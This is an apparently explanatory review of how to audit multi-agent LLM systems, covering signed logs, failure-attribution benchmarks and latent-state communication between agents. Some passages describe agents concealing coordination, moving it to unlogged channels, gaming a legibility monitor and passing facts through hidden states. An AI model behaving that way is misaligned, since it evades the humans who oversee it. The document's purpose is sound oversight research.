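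Nian and colleagues tried to measure how far current software is from this standard and what it would take to reach it. A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings. The scanner rated 269 of them as critical, but only 134 of the 617 were in its highest confidence tier. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it. Nian and colleagues argue that a system that fails basic security checks is unlikely to keep trustworthy records. This seems reasonable, but the scan did not test any records, so it is only indirect evidence about audits.

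A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call before it executes, checks it against the organisation's rules, and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It writes a signed and chained record of every decision. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A run with 100 tool calls would take less than a second longer, not counting the time a nurse needs to approve a letter. By comparison, a single answer from a model takes 1 to 30 seconds. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. However, it records which agent made a call more reliably than the series of delegations that led to it, which is the information the auditor most needs in the case of the wrong letter.

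All of these measurements used tools built by members of the same research group, which has not yet fully audited a working system. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that tamper-evident records of tool calls would slow agents down too much.

### When no one holds the whole trace

So far, the hospital has run all four agents itself. If it buys the booking agent from one company and the writing agent from another, each company holds its own part of the trace, and the hospital may see only the messages that pass between them. The parent link from the letter to the orchestrator survives only if both companies pass on the identifiers. People also copy agents' output into emails and reports, which removes the identifiers. Nian and colleagues list combining partial traces into one verdict as an unsolved problem.

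They also report that implicit execution tracing can recover some of the missing information. It slightly shifts each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, much like a watermark, so an auditor with the keys can estimate from the final text alone which agent wrote which part. In groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. After the researchers removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution fell to between 22% and 24%, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. If that score is simply the share of agents named correctly, guessing among four or five agents would do about as well. The method has to be in place before the run, and it recovers authorship, not permissions or approvals. It might show that the writing agent composed the sentence with the wrong date, but not where the date came from.

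### Recording obligations, causes and changes of state

Three proposals from 2026 add different things to the ordinary trace.

The first, iCORE, records unfinished work. A trace contains only what happened, so if an orchestrator forgets to order a blood test, the trace doesn't show that the test is missing. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines three records, X = (G, Q, Π). G is a graph of actions and their products, Q is a graph of the remaining work and who is responsible for it, and Π links each change in the work to the action and evidence behind it. If Q lists the blood test as required, the test stays open until an agent supplies valid evidence that it is done or no longer needed, and the system may not report success before then.

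The framework also scores the quality of each state of the work by averaging the share of work items whose status the evidence supports and the share for which no other available agent would have been clearly better.

The tests compared agents that could see only parts of this information, agents that could see all of it, and a version that also sent back diagnoses and checked the proposed repairs. They covered 540 episodes under controlled conditions and 108 with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model that chose from a fixed set of options. The full record was enough to reconstruct every defect in the evidence and the assignments, though the framework itself defines what counts as a defect.

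| Version | Final performance, controlled | Final performance, small model |
|---|---|---|
| Best version with partial information | 0.671 | 0.495 |
| Full record, no intervention | 0.638 | 0.356 |
| Full record with diagnoses and checked repairs | 0.789 | 0.667 |

The agents' higher scores came from intervening, and showing them a fuller record did not by itself improve their work. The record may still be useful evidence for an auditor, but the experiments did not measure whether iCORE makes audits by people faster or more accurate.

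Audita is designed for disputes over blame. Each agent signs its messages, cites the earlier messages on which it acted, and states what effect each message should have. In the hospital, the letter would cite the message with the date 12 March, and the auditor could follow the citation back. The system then tests possible causes by replaying the run without them, and grades each agent's responsibility for the outcome. If two agents each order the same wrong letter and either order would have been enough, both orders must change to prevent the letter, so each agent gets a grade of ½. The grades need not add up to 1.

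In tests on mathematics problems that several agents solved together, Audita's grades had an error of 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model that read the log and named a culprit. When Du and Chen forged entries in the records of simulated robot accidents, the verdict from signed records did not change, but the same forgeries in an unsigned copy caused an innocent party to be blamed in all 450 trials. On stored logs that nobody could replay, Audita identified the right agent 41% of the time, no better than language models reading the same logs (41% to 51%). Its advantage depends on replay, so it would be smaller for a hospital that uses a rented model.

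Audita also assumes that agents influence one another only through recorded messages and that nobody steals a signing key. When the researchers moved 31% of the coordination to other channels, the system failed to attribute part of the responsibility, but it made no wrong attributions.

Shah and Kathrotia are more concerned with what happens inside an agent between messages. The program around the model, or harness, controls what the model sees. It loads stored memories, shortens long histories and restores earlier states after a failure. State-transfer auditing adds a record at eight such points. One is compaction, in which the harness replaces old text with a summary. In an experiment they cite, summaries kept on average only 17% of the limits that users had set. Suppose a nurse writes that a patient can't travel on Fridays, the summary drops this, and the agent books a Friday appointment.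 In an ordinary trace, the agent appears to have ignored her. A record of the compaction shows that it no longer had the instruction when it chose the date.

They tested their records on 240 programmed runs, half of which contained a fault.

| Records | Faults detected | Harmless runs flagged | Correct step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
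| State-transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

When the researchers removed the fields that link each piece of text to its source, the last figure fell to 48.3%, which supports the idea that auditors need to know what each step relied on. The 98.3% is less informative, because the researchers planted faults at the points their records cover, and live systems will also fail in other ways. The basic checks took a median of less than 0.1 milliseconds, but detecting that a summary has lost a nurse's instruction through paraphrasing requires another model call.

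The proposals rely on different parties for an accurate record. In Audita, the agent that writes a message also declares what it relied on. The signature proves who made the declaration, but a language model can be wrong about its own reasons. For this reason, Shah and Kathrotia have the harness make the record, and they have to assume that nobody has tampered with the harness and that the operator won't rewrite the log. iCORE assumes that agents cooperate and that developers specify in advance what counts as work and as valid evidence. If the developers also forget the blood test, iCORE will not detect that it is missing. A hospital that mainly wants to find its own mistakes could accept the assumption about the harness, but an insurer in a dispute with the hospital probably could not, and would want signatures and an outside copy of the log.

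### Full logs, privacy and trade secrets

A more complete trace reveals more about patients. In version B, the messages contain diagnoses, so a store of every message is a second copy of the medical record, with its own risk of theft. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full audit records can conflict with data minimisation, the principle in the EU's data-protection law that organisations should keep no more personal data than they need, and they offer no tested way to reconcile the two. The hospital has to decide what to keep beyond any logs the law requires.

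One option is to store fingerprints in the trace instead of the text. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for identifiers, with the full text in an encrypted or restricted store. Without a key, anyone could hash each of the few hundred plausible clinic dates and look for a match. Keyed hashes of the two dates would show that the letter and the booking disagree without revealing either date. Hashes would not help with the missing diagnosis, because a summary never matches the original and somebody has to read both to see what was left out. Screenshots are harder still, because an auditor needs to see the picture itself and a changing screen cannot be fetched again later.

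Deletion also causes a conflict when agents keep memories from one run to the next. Shah and Kathrotia want the hospital to keep the conversation that produced a memory for as long as the memory exists, so that an auditor can trace a bad decision to its source in an earlier session. A hospital that deletes conversations after 30 days would have to delete the memories too, or accept decisions that it can't explain.

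A company that sells a booking agent may regard the agent's instructions as its main asset and refuse to put them in a hospital's log. It could instead give the hospital a fingerprint of the instructions, which would be enough to show whether they had changed since the hospital tested the agent. But the fingerprint would not show whether the instructions tell the agent to fill empty clinics before it considers urgency. To check that, the hospital would need a right in its contract for an independent auditor to read the text.

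## Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

With a good trace, the hospital's auditor can see what each agent did. The auditor still has to work out which action caused the failure, a task researchers call failure attribution. The answer depends partly on what counts as a cause.

### The decisive error and the point of no return

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look for the decisive error, which is the earliest action whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τ′(i, t) be the run that would have followed if agent i had acted correctly at step t. The candidates are

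C(τ) = {(i, t) : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′(i, t)) = 0},

and the decisive error is the candidate with the smallest t.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for what one could call the point of no return, the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. In the same notation,

t* = min {t : Z(τ≤t ⊕ c) = 1 for every feasible continuation c},

where τ≤t is the run up to and including step t, and ⊕ joins a continuation to it. The responsible agent is the one that acted at t*.

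In many runs, the two definitions pick out the same step. But suppose a patient of the hospital takes warfarin, a blood thinner that is dangerous in combination with the painkiller ibuprofen, and version B handles the discharge like this:

| Step | Event | Would correcting this step have prevented the harm? | Could the run still succeed afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The record agent summarises the record and leaves out warfarin | Yes | Yes, if the risk agent notices |
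| 2 | The risk agent has instructions to compare the summary with the pharmacy's list, but skips this | Yes | No, because no later agent can see the list |
| 3 | The booking agent books a routine visit | No | No |
| 4 | The writing agent sends a letter that recommends ibuprofen for pain | Yes, but the agent had no reason to leave the advice out | No, because nobody can recall the letter |

The record agent is responsible if we look for the decisive error, which is the omission at step 1, but the risk agent is responsible if we look for the point of no return, which is step 2. If the writing agent had also been able to open the pharmacy's list, the run could have succeeded until the letter went out, and the point of no return would have been step 4.

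Chen and colleagues add a rule that an early mistake counts as recoverable if a later agent has the explicit job of catching it, and the blame then falls on that agent for missing it. If the risk agent's instructions had not mentioned the pharmacy's list, the blame would presumably stay with the record agent, even though the risk agent could have noticed the omission. *DeFA* (2026), another attribution method, checks whether a correct alternative was feasible at the time. This matters at step 4, where the writing agent had no way of knowing about the warfarin.

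Both definitions require judging runs that never happened. Zhang, Yin and colleagues assume that the later agents act correctly after the correction, but in a real rerun they might make new mistakes. The other definition depends on what counts as a "feasible continuation". A language model may do almost anything with some small probability, so if every lucky accident counted as feasible, few failures would be inevitable before the last step.

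### The first tests

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built Who&When to test automatic attribution. It contains 184 failure logs in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive error. The logs come from 127 multi-agent systems, but this number overstates their variety because a program called CaptainAgent assembled 126 of them, each for a single question. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents led by an orchestrator. The questions require web searches and several steps of reasoning.

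Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels, or about 27 minutes per failure. They had to visit websites themselves to find out whether an agent had missed a fact or the site didn't contain it. In many logs several agents had made mistakes, and the experts had to decide which mistake was serious enough to cause the failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and they often disagreed when they voted on one another's doubtful cases. They discussed these cases until they agreed. The final labels are therefore careful judgments about what would have happened without the mistake, and nobody confirmed them by rerunning the systems.

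The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the errors in three ways. It either read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first step it judged to be the mistake, or did a binary search, repeatedly choosing the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake. The table averages results from tests in which the model was given the right answer to the original question and tests in which it was not.

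| Method | Agent, CaptainAgent logs | Step, CaptainAgent logs | Agent, Magentic-One logs | Step, Magentic-One logs | Tokens per Magentic-One log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% | none |
| Whole log | 52.7% | 13.0% | 54.3% | 4.4% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 30.6% | 20.4% | 33.6% | 7.9% | 87,720 |
| Binary search | 37.1% | 20.3% | 44.0% | 6.9% | 34,659 |

The model named the right agent most often when it read the whole log at once, probably because it could compare all the agents before deciding. But this method was worse than guessing at finding the step on the CaptainAgent logs. Going through the log step by step found the right step more often but used five times as many tokens on the Magentic-One logs. The paper's headline figures, 53.5% for agents and 14.2% for steps, come from different methods, so no single method achieved both.

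Combining methods worked better on the Magentic-One logs. The model first read the whole log to name an agent, then went through only that agent's actions step by step. This found the right step in 12.3% of the logs and used 149,177 tokens per log. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, the three basic methods almost never found the right step.

Even so, an inaccurate method can save an auditor some reading. In 43% of the Magentic-One logs, the whole-log method picked a step within five steps of the correct one. All three methods also matched the experts in identifying the web-browsing agent as the cause of the most failures. A hospital could learn from such results which agent to repair first, even if it could not trust the result for any one letter.

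### What fuller traces and newer methods add

The Who&When logs contain what the agents produced but not what they received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the cases, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from such a log. Their own collection, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs with each agent's instructions and inputs, the tool results, the system's design and a runnable copy of the system. They then hid parts of this record from an AI auditor based on GPT-4o, which could look up individual steps and was given the correct answer to the task.

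| What the auditor could see | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Everything except the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Everything except the agents' setup and the system's design | 57% | 23% |
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |

The reported 76% gain in identifying the step is relative to a low starting point, and the absolute gain is 13 percentage points. The agents' inputs made the largest difference, which supports keeping a record of what each agent received as well as what it sent. When the auditor did not know the right answer, its accuracy with the full trace fell to 59% for identifying the agent and 26% for identifying the step.

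Early errors were much harder to find in the Magentic-One runs. The auditor found the right step in 8% of cases when the error was in the first third of the run, and in 52% when it was in the last third. A bad plan or an incomplete summary often looks harmless until something fails much later.

One of the three systems in TraceElephant, SWE-Agent, is a single agent that repairs software. The annotators treated its planning and tool-use modules as separate components. The auditor named the right component in 63.6% of SWE-Agent's failures and the right step in 29.6%, compared with about 67% and 31% for the multi-agent systems. The comparison is weak because SWE-Agent had different tasks and only 44 failed runs, but it doesn't support the idea that attribution is easier with one agent.

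*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Who&When, so its results can be compared with others on the same logs. The method first prompts a language model to list every deviation in the log, however small, and to draw a graph of how steps depend on one another. The model may link step p to a later step q only if it judges that q would not have happened without p and that p was enough to cause q. The method then uses the graph to propose a decisive error.

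A smaller model then searches the steps linked to that proposal. It writes a corrected version of the log and imagines how the run would have ended if only the first i steps had been correct. S(i) measures how close this imagined ending is to the right answer, and the value of correcting step i is

ΔS(i) = S(i) − S(i − 1).

The search follows the links as long as the value is positive, and the model then chooses the decisive error from the collected steps. The accuracies below are averages over six language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

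| Method | Correct step, CaptainAgent logs | Correct step, Magentic-One logs | Tokens per log, approx. | Time per log, approx. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 20.8% | 3.7% | 6,000 | 15 seconds |
| Step by step | 27.7% | 13.5% | 9,000 | 61 seconds |
| Binary search | 25.1% | 8.3% | 12,000 | 25 seconds |
| ECHO | 32.3% | 16.7% | 12,000 | 31 seconds |
| DCFA | 44.8% | 20.7% | 32,000 | 300 seconds |

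This is a clear improvement, and five minutes of computing is little compared with 27 minutes of an expert's time. But the best result on the Magentic-One logs, with GPT-5, was only 24.1% (14 of 58 logs). ECHO, the strongest competing method, had no official code, so Wang, Wang and colleagues rebuilt it from its description. Chen and colleagues also tried to rebuild ECHO and three similar methods but could not match their published results, so small differences between methods are somewhat suspect.

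*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, October 2026) reports a further gain of 3.45 percentage points in step accuracy on the Magentic-One logs over the best earlier method in its comparison, which amounts to finding the correct step in two more of the 58 logs. The models in all these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and the newest models may well do better.

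### Warnings while the run continues

All of these methods explain a failure after the patient has the letter. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tries to catch the error during the run. After each step, its auditor uses only the steps so far to decide whether to let the run continue or stop it with an alarm that identifies a step and an agent. In the warfarin example, an alarm after step 1 or step 2 would leave time to hold the letter.

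To train such an auditor, the researchers collected about 2,300 runs in mathematics, programming and general research tasks. They kept successful runs only if the answer was right, every tool call was valid and every step served the goal. Some of the failed runs had failed naturally, and several language models proposed and checked which step was decisive. For the others, the researchers inserted a mistake into a successful run, let the agents continue, and kept the run if it then failed.

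Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, was trained in two stages. It first learned from pairs of partial runs that were identical except that one ended just before the decisive error and the other just after it. It then received rewards for naming the right agent and for coming close to the right step.

On held-out test runs, the trained auditor raised a false alarm in 2.4% of the good runs and found the exact step in 59.5% of the failed ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest general-purpose model tested, found the exact step in 54.0% but raised a false alarm in 43.2% of the good runs. For a hospital with 200 discharges a day, that would mean about 5 false alarms a day with the trained auditor and about 86 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On a score that penalises both missed errors and wrong steps, the trained auditor reached 66.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 46.6. The gap was smaller (48.7 to 41.8) on the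 general research tasks, which are closest to the hospital's.

A hospital should expect more false alarms than this test suggests. The test runs came from the same collection as the training runs, and the good runs did not include any in which one agent made a mistake and another repaired it. Ordinary successful runs contain many of these repaired mistakes.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also tested their auditor on Who&When and report that it found the right step in 57.7% of cases, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. These percentages match 15 out of 26 and 16 out of 42. If they come from those counts, the two scores cover different numbers of runs, and neither their difference nor a comparison with DCFA means much.

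Timing also matters more for an alarm than for a diagnosis after the event. In one published example, a search agent returned the wrong town at step 3, and the auditor named the right agent but gave step 5. An investigator would still find the mistake, but in the hospital an alarm two steps late could come after the letter. The paper also leaves unclear when the alarm is due, because its formula and its explanation in words define the target differently. The formula describes a decisive error, while the explanation describes an error from which no later step can recover. In the warfarin run, the formula would place the alarm at step 1 and the explanation at step 2.

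### Several culprits, or none

In Who&When and TraceElephant, the correct answer for each run is one agent and one step. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma et al., 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, criticises this assumption because in real systems several causes often interact and produce several effects.

In the warfarin run, correcting either the omission or the missed check would have prevented the harm, so both steps are in C(τ). Zhang, Yin and colleagues choose the earlier one by convention. This shows the hospital where the trouble began, but it doesn't make the missed check any less of a fault.

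Other failures have two causes, either of which is enough on its own. Suppose the letter recommends ibuprofen and also gives the wrong clinic date. Correcting only one mistake still leaves a bad letter, so neither is a decisive error unless one assumes that the other agents would also have acted correctly. For such cases, Wang, Wang and colleagues define the decisive error as the one whose correction reduces the failure most.

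In one example from Who&When, agents had to find a missing character in a computer program. A web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on at step 9, and an assistant invented a solution at step 12. According to DCFA, correcting step 8 or step 9 would have helped but not solved the problem, so it identified step 12 as the cause of the failure.

The formula for ΔS partly determines this kind of result because it adds corrections in order. If the outcome is all or nothing, the formula assigns the whole gain to the correction that completes the repair. This is the correction of the earlier mistake if correcting either one would have been enough, and of the later mistake if both corrections were necessary. An auditor could easily mistake this effect of the order for a finding about blame.

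*ASCon* (2026) defines the right answer as a list of faulty agents, each with its faulty steps and types of failure, rather than a single culprit. In the hospital example, the list would contain the record agent with an omission and the risk agent with a missed check. Du and Chen's Audita also avoids forcing a choice between agents by grading each one's share of responsibility. Lists and grades are harder to score than a single name, but they describe the warfarin run better.

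Any method that chooses from the steps in a trace has difficulty with omissions. The risk agent's missing comparison left no entry, so the auditor can find it only by checking the agent's actions against its instructions. If the orchestrator never asks for a blood test, the closest thing to a faulty step is the plan that omits it. Liao and colleagues therefore check whether required actions took place. They search separately for loops, in which agents repeat the same failed attempt, and attribute repeated errors to the first occurrence.

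Testing whether a correction would have saved the run requires rerunning it with the correction in place. DCFA and the method of Liao and colleagues only use a language model to predict the result. Real reruns take a lot of computing because agents behave differently each time, and one success could be luck, so each test has to be repeated. Testing every step of a 30-step run 20 times would take 600 partial runs, or roughly the computing of 300 full ones. The hospital would also need simulated calendars and mailboxes so that the tests did not book real appointments or send real letters.

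To reduce computation, Chen and colleagues tested at most three suspected steps and watched only the next three steps after each correction. This raised accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% for identifying the step and from 65.9% to 66.7% for identifying the agent. The test can show that a correction removes a particular mistake, but not that the whole task would have succeeded. They stopped early partly because later steps add random variation and because many failures came from the system's design, so correcting one step might not make the run succeed.

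In those cases the fault may not belong to any agent. Suppose the hospital had never given any agent access to the pharmacy's list, and the record listed the patient's medicines in a scanned letter that the record agent could not read. Each agent would have done its job with the information it had. A method that must return an agent and a step would still name one, most likely the record agent, and the hospital might then rewrite that agent's instructions instead of giving it access to the list. Qi and colleagues' classification, AgentFail, also includes causes in the workflow and in the platform on which the agents run. An auditor should be able to choose these causes, or to report that the trace is not enough to identify the cause.

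### From an agent to a responsible party

Even if the hospital correctly traces the failure to the record agent, it still has to work out who is responsible for the patient's injury. Different people may have supplied the agent's model, instructions, tools and access to data. Perhaps the supplier told the agent to keep summaries under 100 words, or the hospital's IT staff blocked its access to the pharmacy's list. The model's developer may have released a new version that reads records less accurately, or a manager may have removed a nurse's review to save time. If the same model runs all four agents, "the record agent" mainly refers to a set of instructions.

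Finding the cause is harder still if a nurse had to approve the letter with the full record in front of her. The run could still have succeeded until she approved it, so her decision would be the point of no return. The attribution methods would never name her, because they choose only among the system's own agents or components. They also couldn't show whether she had enough time to read the record, which matters if the hospital wants to blame her.

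A complete trace can help separate these possibilities, but whether someone should have acted differently also depends on what they knew, what their contract required and what their profession expects, and most of that is outside the trace. Wang, Wang and colleagues describe their method as a diagnostic aid, not an automated mechanism for judgment or accountability, and warn that relying on it without human oversight could lead people to misread who is responsible. Even with a full trace and the correct answer to the task, the AI auditor in TraceElephant identified the wrong agent in about a third of the failures, so a hospital that relied on it to decide which supplier to complain to would often choose the wrong company.

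## Coordination that auditors cannot see or interpret

An auditor who finds the right agent and step may still not understand a failure that arose from how the agents worked together. Auditors can fail to see or understand coordination for four reasons. The messages may be readable, but no single transcript contains the whole plan. Agents may influence one another through a shared calendar or file that nobody logs as communication. Agents may use shorthand that only someone who knows its history can understand. And some systems pass a model's internal numbers between agents instead of text. The remedy depends on whether there is too much to read, the developers chose a channel that people can't read, or the agents are concealing something.

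### A plan that no transcript contains

Suppose the hospital tells the orchestrator in version B to work faster, and the orchestrator asks the record agent for shorter summaries. Summaries for patients with long histories lose the most detail. The risk agent treats a short summary as a sign of a simple case, and the booking agent gives low-risk patients the later appointments. After a few weeks the sickest patients wait longest, although no agent wrote down a plan to delay them and every transcript looks reasonable.

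Reid and colleagues call this problem oversight illegibility. The deliberation behind a decision is scattered over several agents' contexts and handovers, so no single log contains all of it. The problem gets worse when agents act faster than people can review. Reviewers then trust automated output too readily, approve repeated requests by reflex, and may eventually lose the skill to judge the work.

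The auditor would need linked traces, a map of which agent passed information to which, and data on many patients. In the example, a simple plot of waiting time against the length of the patient's record would reveal the pattern sooner than any transcript. The handover forms that Reid and colleagues recommend would help here too, if they showed reviewers the objective, sender, receiver and task. The report also suggests testing reviewers by having them reconstruct completed runs and say where someone could have intervened. The organisation would measure their accuracy, their speed and the handovers they miss.

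There is fairly good evidence that the sheer volume of logs makes them hard to audit. Psychologists have long studied automation bias and decision fatigue, and experts were slow to find even the one agent responsible for the failure in each Who&When log. It is less clear how often reviewers of deployed systems miss a pattern that spans several agents.

### Influence without messages

Suppose version B handles two patients at once. One booking agent provisionally holds three clinic slots while it compares them. The other finds the clinic full and books its patient for three weeks later. A second afterwards, the first agent releases two of the slots. The agents never exchanged a message, and each run's trace looks faultless because the cause of the second patient's delay is in the first patient's run.

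Besides a log organised by run, the auditor would therefore need a history of the calendar itself, showing every read, hold, change and release, and the run responsible for each. The auditor would need the same kind of history for a shared cache, since one agent may record that a clinic closes on Fridays and others may rely on that record after the opening hours have changed. In a market, agents affect one another through prices, so the auditor would need the bids and the prices each agent saw.

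The iCORE record described by Zhang, Yang and colleagues covers part of this, because it includes which later actions used each plan, tool result or partial answer. But it would omit a calendar that no developer had thought of as a channel.

Influence of this kind can also change behaviour over time. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) describes a hypothetical fleet of 100 fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a catch. Fewer captains may heed the next warning, although no captain has persuaded another. The essay is an argument by analogy and gives no measurements. It is easy to show that agents can interact through a shared resource, but much harder to establish how often this causes harm in practice.

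### Shorthand and drifting language

Agents that keep memories can develop their own shorthand. The booking agent might write "std hold, no ltr" to mean that it has reserved a slot and the letter must wait for the nurse. Someone who has not seen the earlier exchanges could reasonably think the patient needs no letter. To interpret such a message, the auditor needs the exchange that introduced the phrase, the memory that preserved it, and several examples of what the receiving agent did after reading it.

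According to Reid and colleagues, today's agents use readable language largely because their models learned from human text. Further training for speed or task success could push them towards communication that is efficient but hard to read. They treat this as an open problem, so it is a plausible risk rather than an established trend. Using handover forms and restating messages in plain words before delivery both reduce the risk. Reid and colleagues also advise against training agents on a legibility monitor's scores, because this would reward them for satisfying the monitor rather than for being clear.

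Agents might also conceal their coordination deliberately. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence of this, but the evidence comes from simulations and from models that were rewarded in training for doing so.

### Models that exchange numbers instead of text

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer outputs a new list, called a hidden state. Each layer also stores a key and a value for every token. When the model processes later tokens, it uses the keys to find relevant earlier ones and takes information from their values. These keys and values make up the KV cache. In latent communication, an agent passes embeddings, hidden states or a KV cache directly to another agent. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews 18 such methods.

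Developers want agents to exchange hidden states instead of text because writing and rereading text takes time and discards information. Liu calculates that a token carries at most 15 to 17 bits, while a hidden state can store more than 40,000. The hidden-state figure measures capacity and does not show how much of that capacity holds useful information.

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, present a system called LatentMAS. Each agent reads the question and its instructions in the usual way. Instead of choosing a next word, it takes its last hidden state h, converts it into the form of an input e, and feeds it back into the model:

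e = hWₐ,  with Wₐ ≈ W⁺ₒᵤₜWᵢₙ

The matrix Wᵢₙ turns tokens into embeddings, Wₒᵤₜ turns hidden states into scores for the possible next tokens, and the plus sign marks a pseudo-inverse, which approximately undoes a matrix. The agent repeats this step up to 80 times. The system then copies the agent's KV cache, layer by layer, and places it in front of the next agent's cache. The next agent continues as if it had done the earlier reading and reasoning itself, and only the last agent writes text.

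On MedQA, a test of medical exam questions, a chain of four agents built on the Qwen3-8B model gave these results:

| System | Correct answers | Output tokens | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 53.0% | 2,098 | 476 |
| Four agents, text | 75.0% | 4,260 | 1,923 |
| Four agents, internal states | 75.3% | 1,555 | 928 |

The main benefit of LatentMAS is speed. Over nine tests, it was on average 4 to 4.3 times as fast as the same arrangements using text and produced 71% to 84% fewer output tokens. Its accuracy was only 2.8% to 4.6% higher than theirs. The paper's headline accuracy gain of up to 14.6% is over a single agent. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) reports that, in early experiments, exchange between different models was 8.5 times as fast as with text.

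If version B worked this way, the hospital's trace would contain the patient's record and the letter, with no readable summary or risk assessment between them, so the auditor could not check a summary for a missing diagnosis. But the cache also covers the text that the first agent read, so the record agent could no longer lose the mention of warfarin by leaving it out of a summary. The auditor would have to find out whether the later agents used that information.

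Zou and colleagues offer a debug mode that converts the internal states into text. This mode would help during development, but for a later audit the hospital would need to have saved the states and kept access to the exact model. The text could also leave out some of what the states contain.

In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) swapped caches to test whether receivers use what they get. In one set of tests, only the sender saw a list of four made-up names and code words, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given code word. With the right cache, a receiver built on Qwen3-8B always answered correctly. With a cache that held an irrelevant list, it was right 23% to 25% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. When it received the cache from a different question, about 64% of its answers matched that question's list. Private facts, including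 wrong ones, can therefore pass between agents without appearing in text.

On standard tests, where the receiver could solve the problem alone, the right cache raised accuracy by less than 2.8 percentage points compared with another question's cache. On MedQA, replacing the cache with zeros reduced accuracy by 14.7 points, but using another question's cache reduced it by only 0.4. An auditor who only deleted the message would wrongly conclude that its content was important.

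In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) found that content had a larger effect in some tests. Messages raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 15 points. Messages taken from a different problem still raised it by 8.3 points, so the other 6.7 depended on the right content. On the easier problems of GSM8K, the right content added 5.2 points, which is above the limit that Cheng and colleagues found for the same model. The two groups used different problems, and Zhang and Emu tested only 100, while Cheng and colleagues tested 500 in each of five repetitions, so Cheng and colleagues' smaller estimate for GSM8K deserves more weight. Both groups agree that overall accuracy does not show how a message affected its receiver.

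Software can recover some of the content. In Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, a small model reads a compressed copy of the cache and estimates the answers to a list of factual questions. The auditor compares these with the sender's public statement, using the score

Γ = (1/k) Σᵢ log p(âᵢ | cache, qᵢ),

where qᵢ is one of k questions, âᵢ is the answer that the public statement implies, and p is the probability that the reader gives to this answer. A low score means that the cache and the statement disagree. The threshold comes from normal messages, so that about 5% of them cause a false alarm.

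In tests with artificial messages, the method detected 93.1% of message replacements. If the hospital checked one message for each of 200 daily discharges, it would get about 10 false alarms a day. The guarantee on false alarms holds only if new messages resemble those used to set the threshold. The auditor must know in advance what to ask and cannot see anything lost in the compression. For harmful coordination, *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) proposes keeping each transmitted state with the receiver's next action and testing whether the action changes when the message is replaced or blocked.

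Design is the best supported of the three explanations for opacity, because these systems produce no text for auditors to read, and it is also the easiest to avoid. According to Liu, the methods need access to the internals of both models, which a hospital renting a model over the internet would not normally have, and the models usually need to be of a similar type. Liu recommends using text, which also serves as an audit log, wherever people must oversee the exchange or it crosses between organisations.

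### Measuring coordination without reading the messages

An auditor can also look for coordination in what the agents do. The basic quantity is mutual information, I(X; Y), the amount in bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, divide the information that two agents' actions X₁ and X₂ give about an outcome Y into four parts:

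I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

Red is redundant information, which either agent's action provides on its own. Un₁ and Un₂ are the information that only the first or only the second agent's action provides. Syn is synergy, the information available only from both actions together.

Suppose two booking agents each choose the morning or afternoon clinic at random, and the clinic has a clash if they choose the same one. Knowing one choice doesn't help predict a clash, but knowing both is enough to tell, so all of the information, 1 bit, is synergy. Yet the agents have not coordinated, and two coin flips would produce the same synergy.

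For this reason, Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, asks how well the group's present state predicts its future. One of his scores is

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁),

where Vₜ is an outcome for the whole group at time t and Xₖ,ₜ is the action of agent k. Coins that clash today say nothing about tomorrow, so they score 0. If the two agents clash exactly every other day, today's outcome predicts tomorrow's perfectly, while either agent's choice alone still predicts nothing. S is then 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit.

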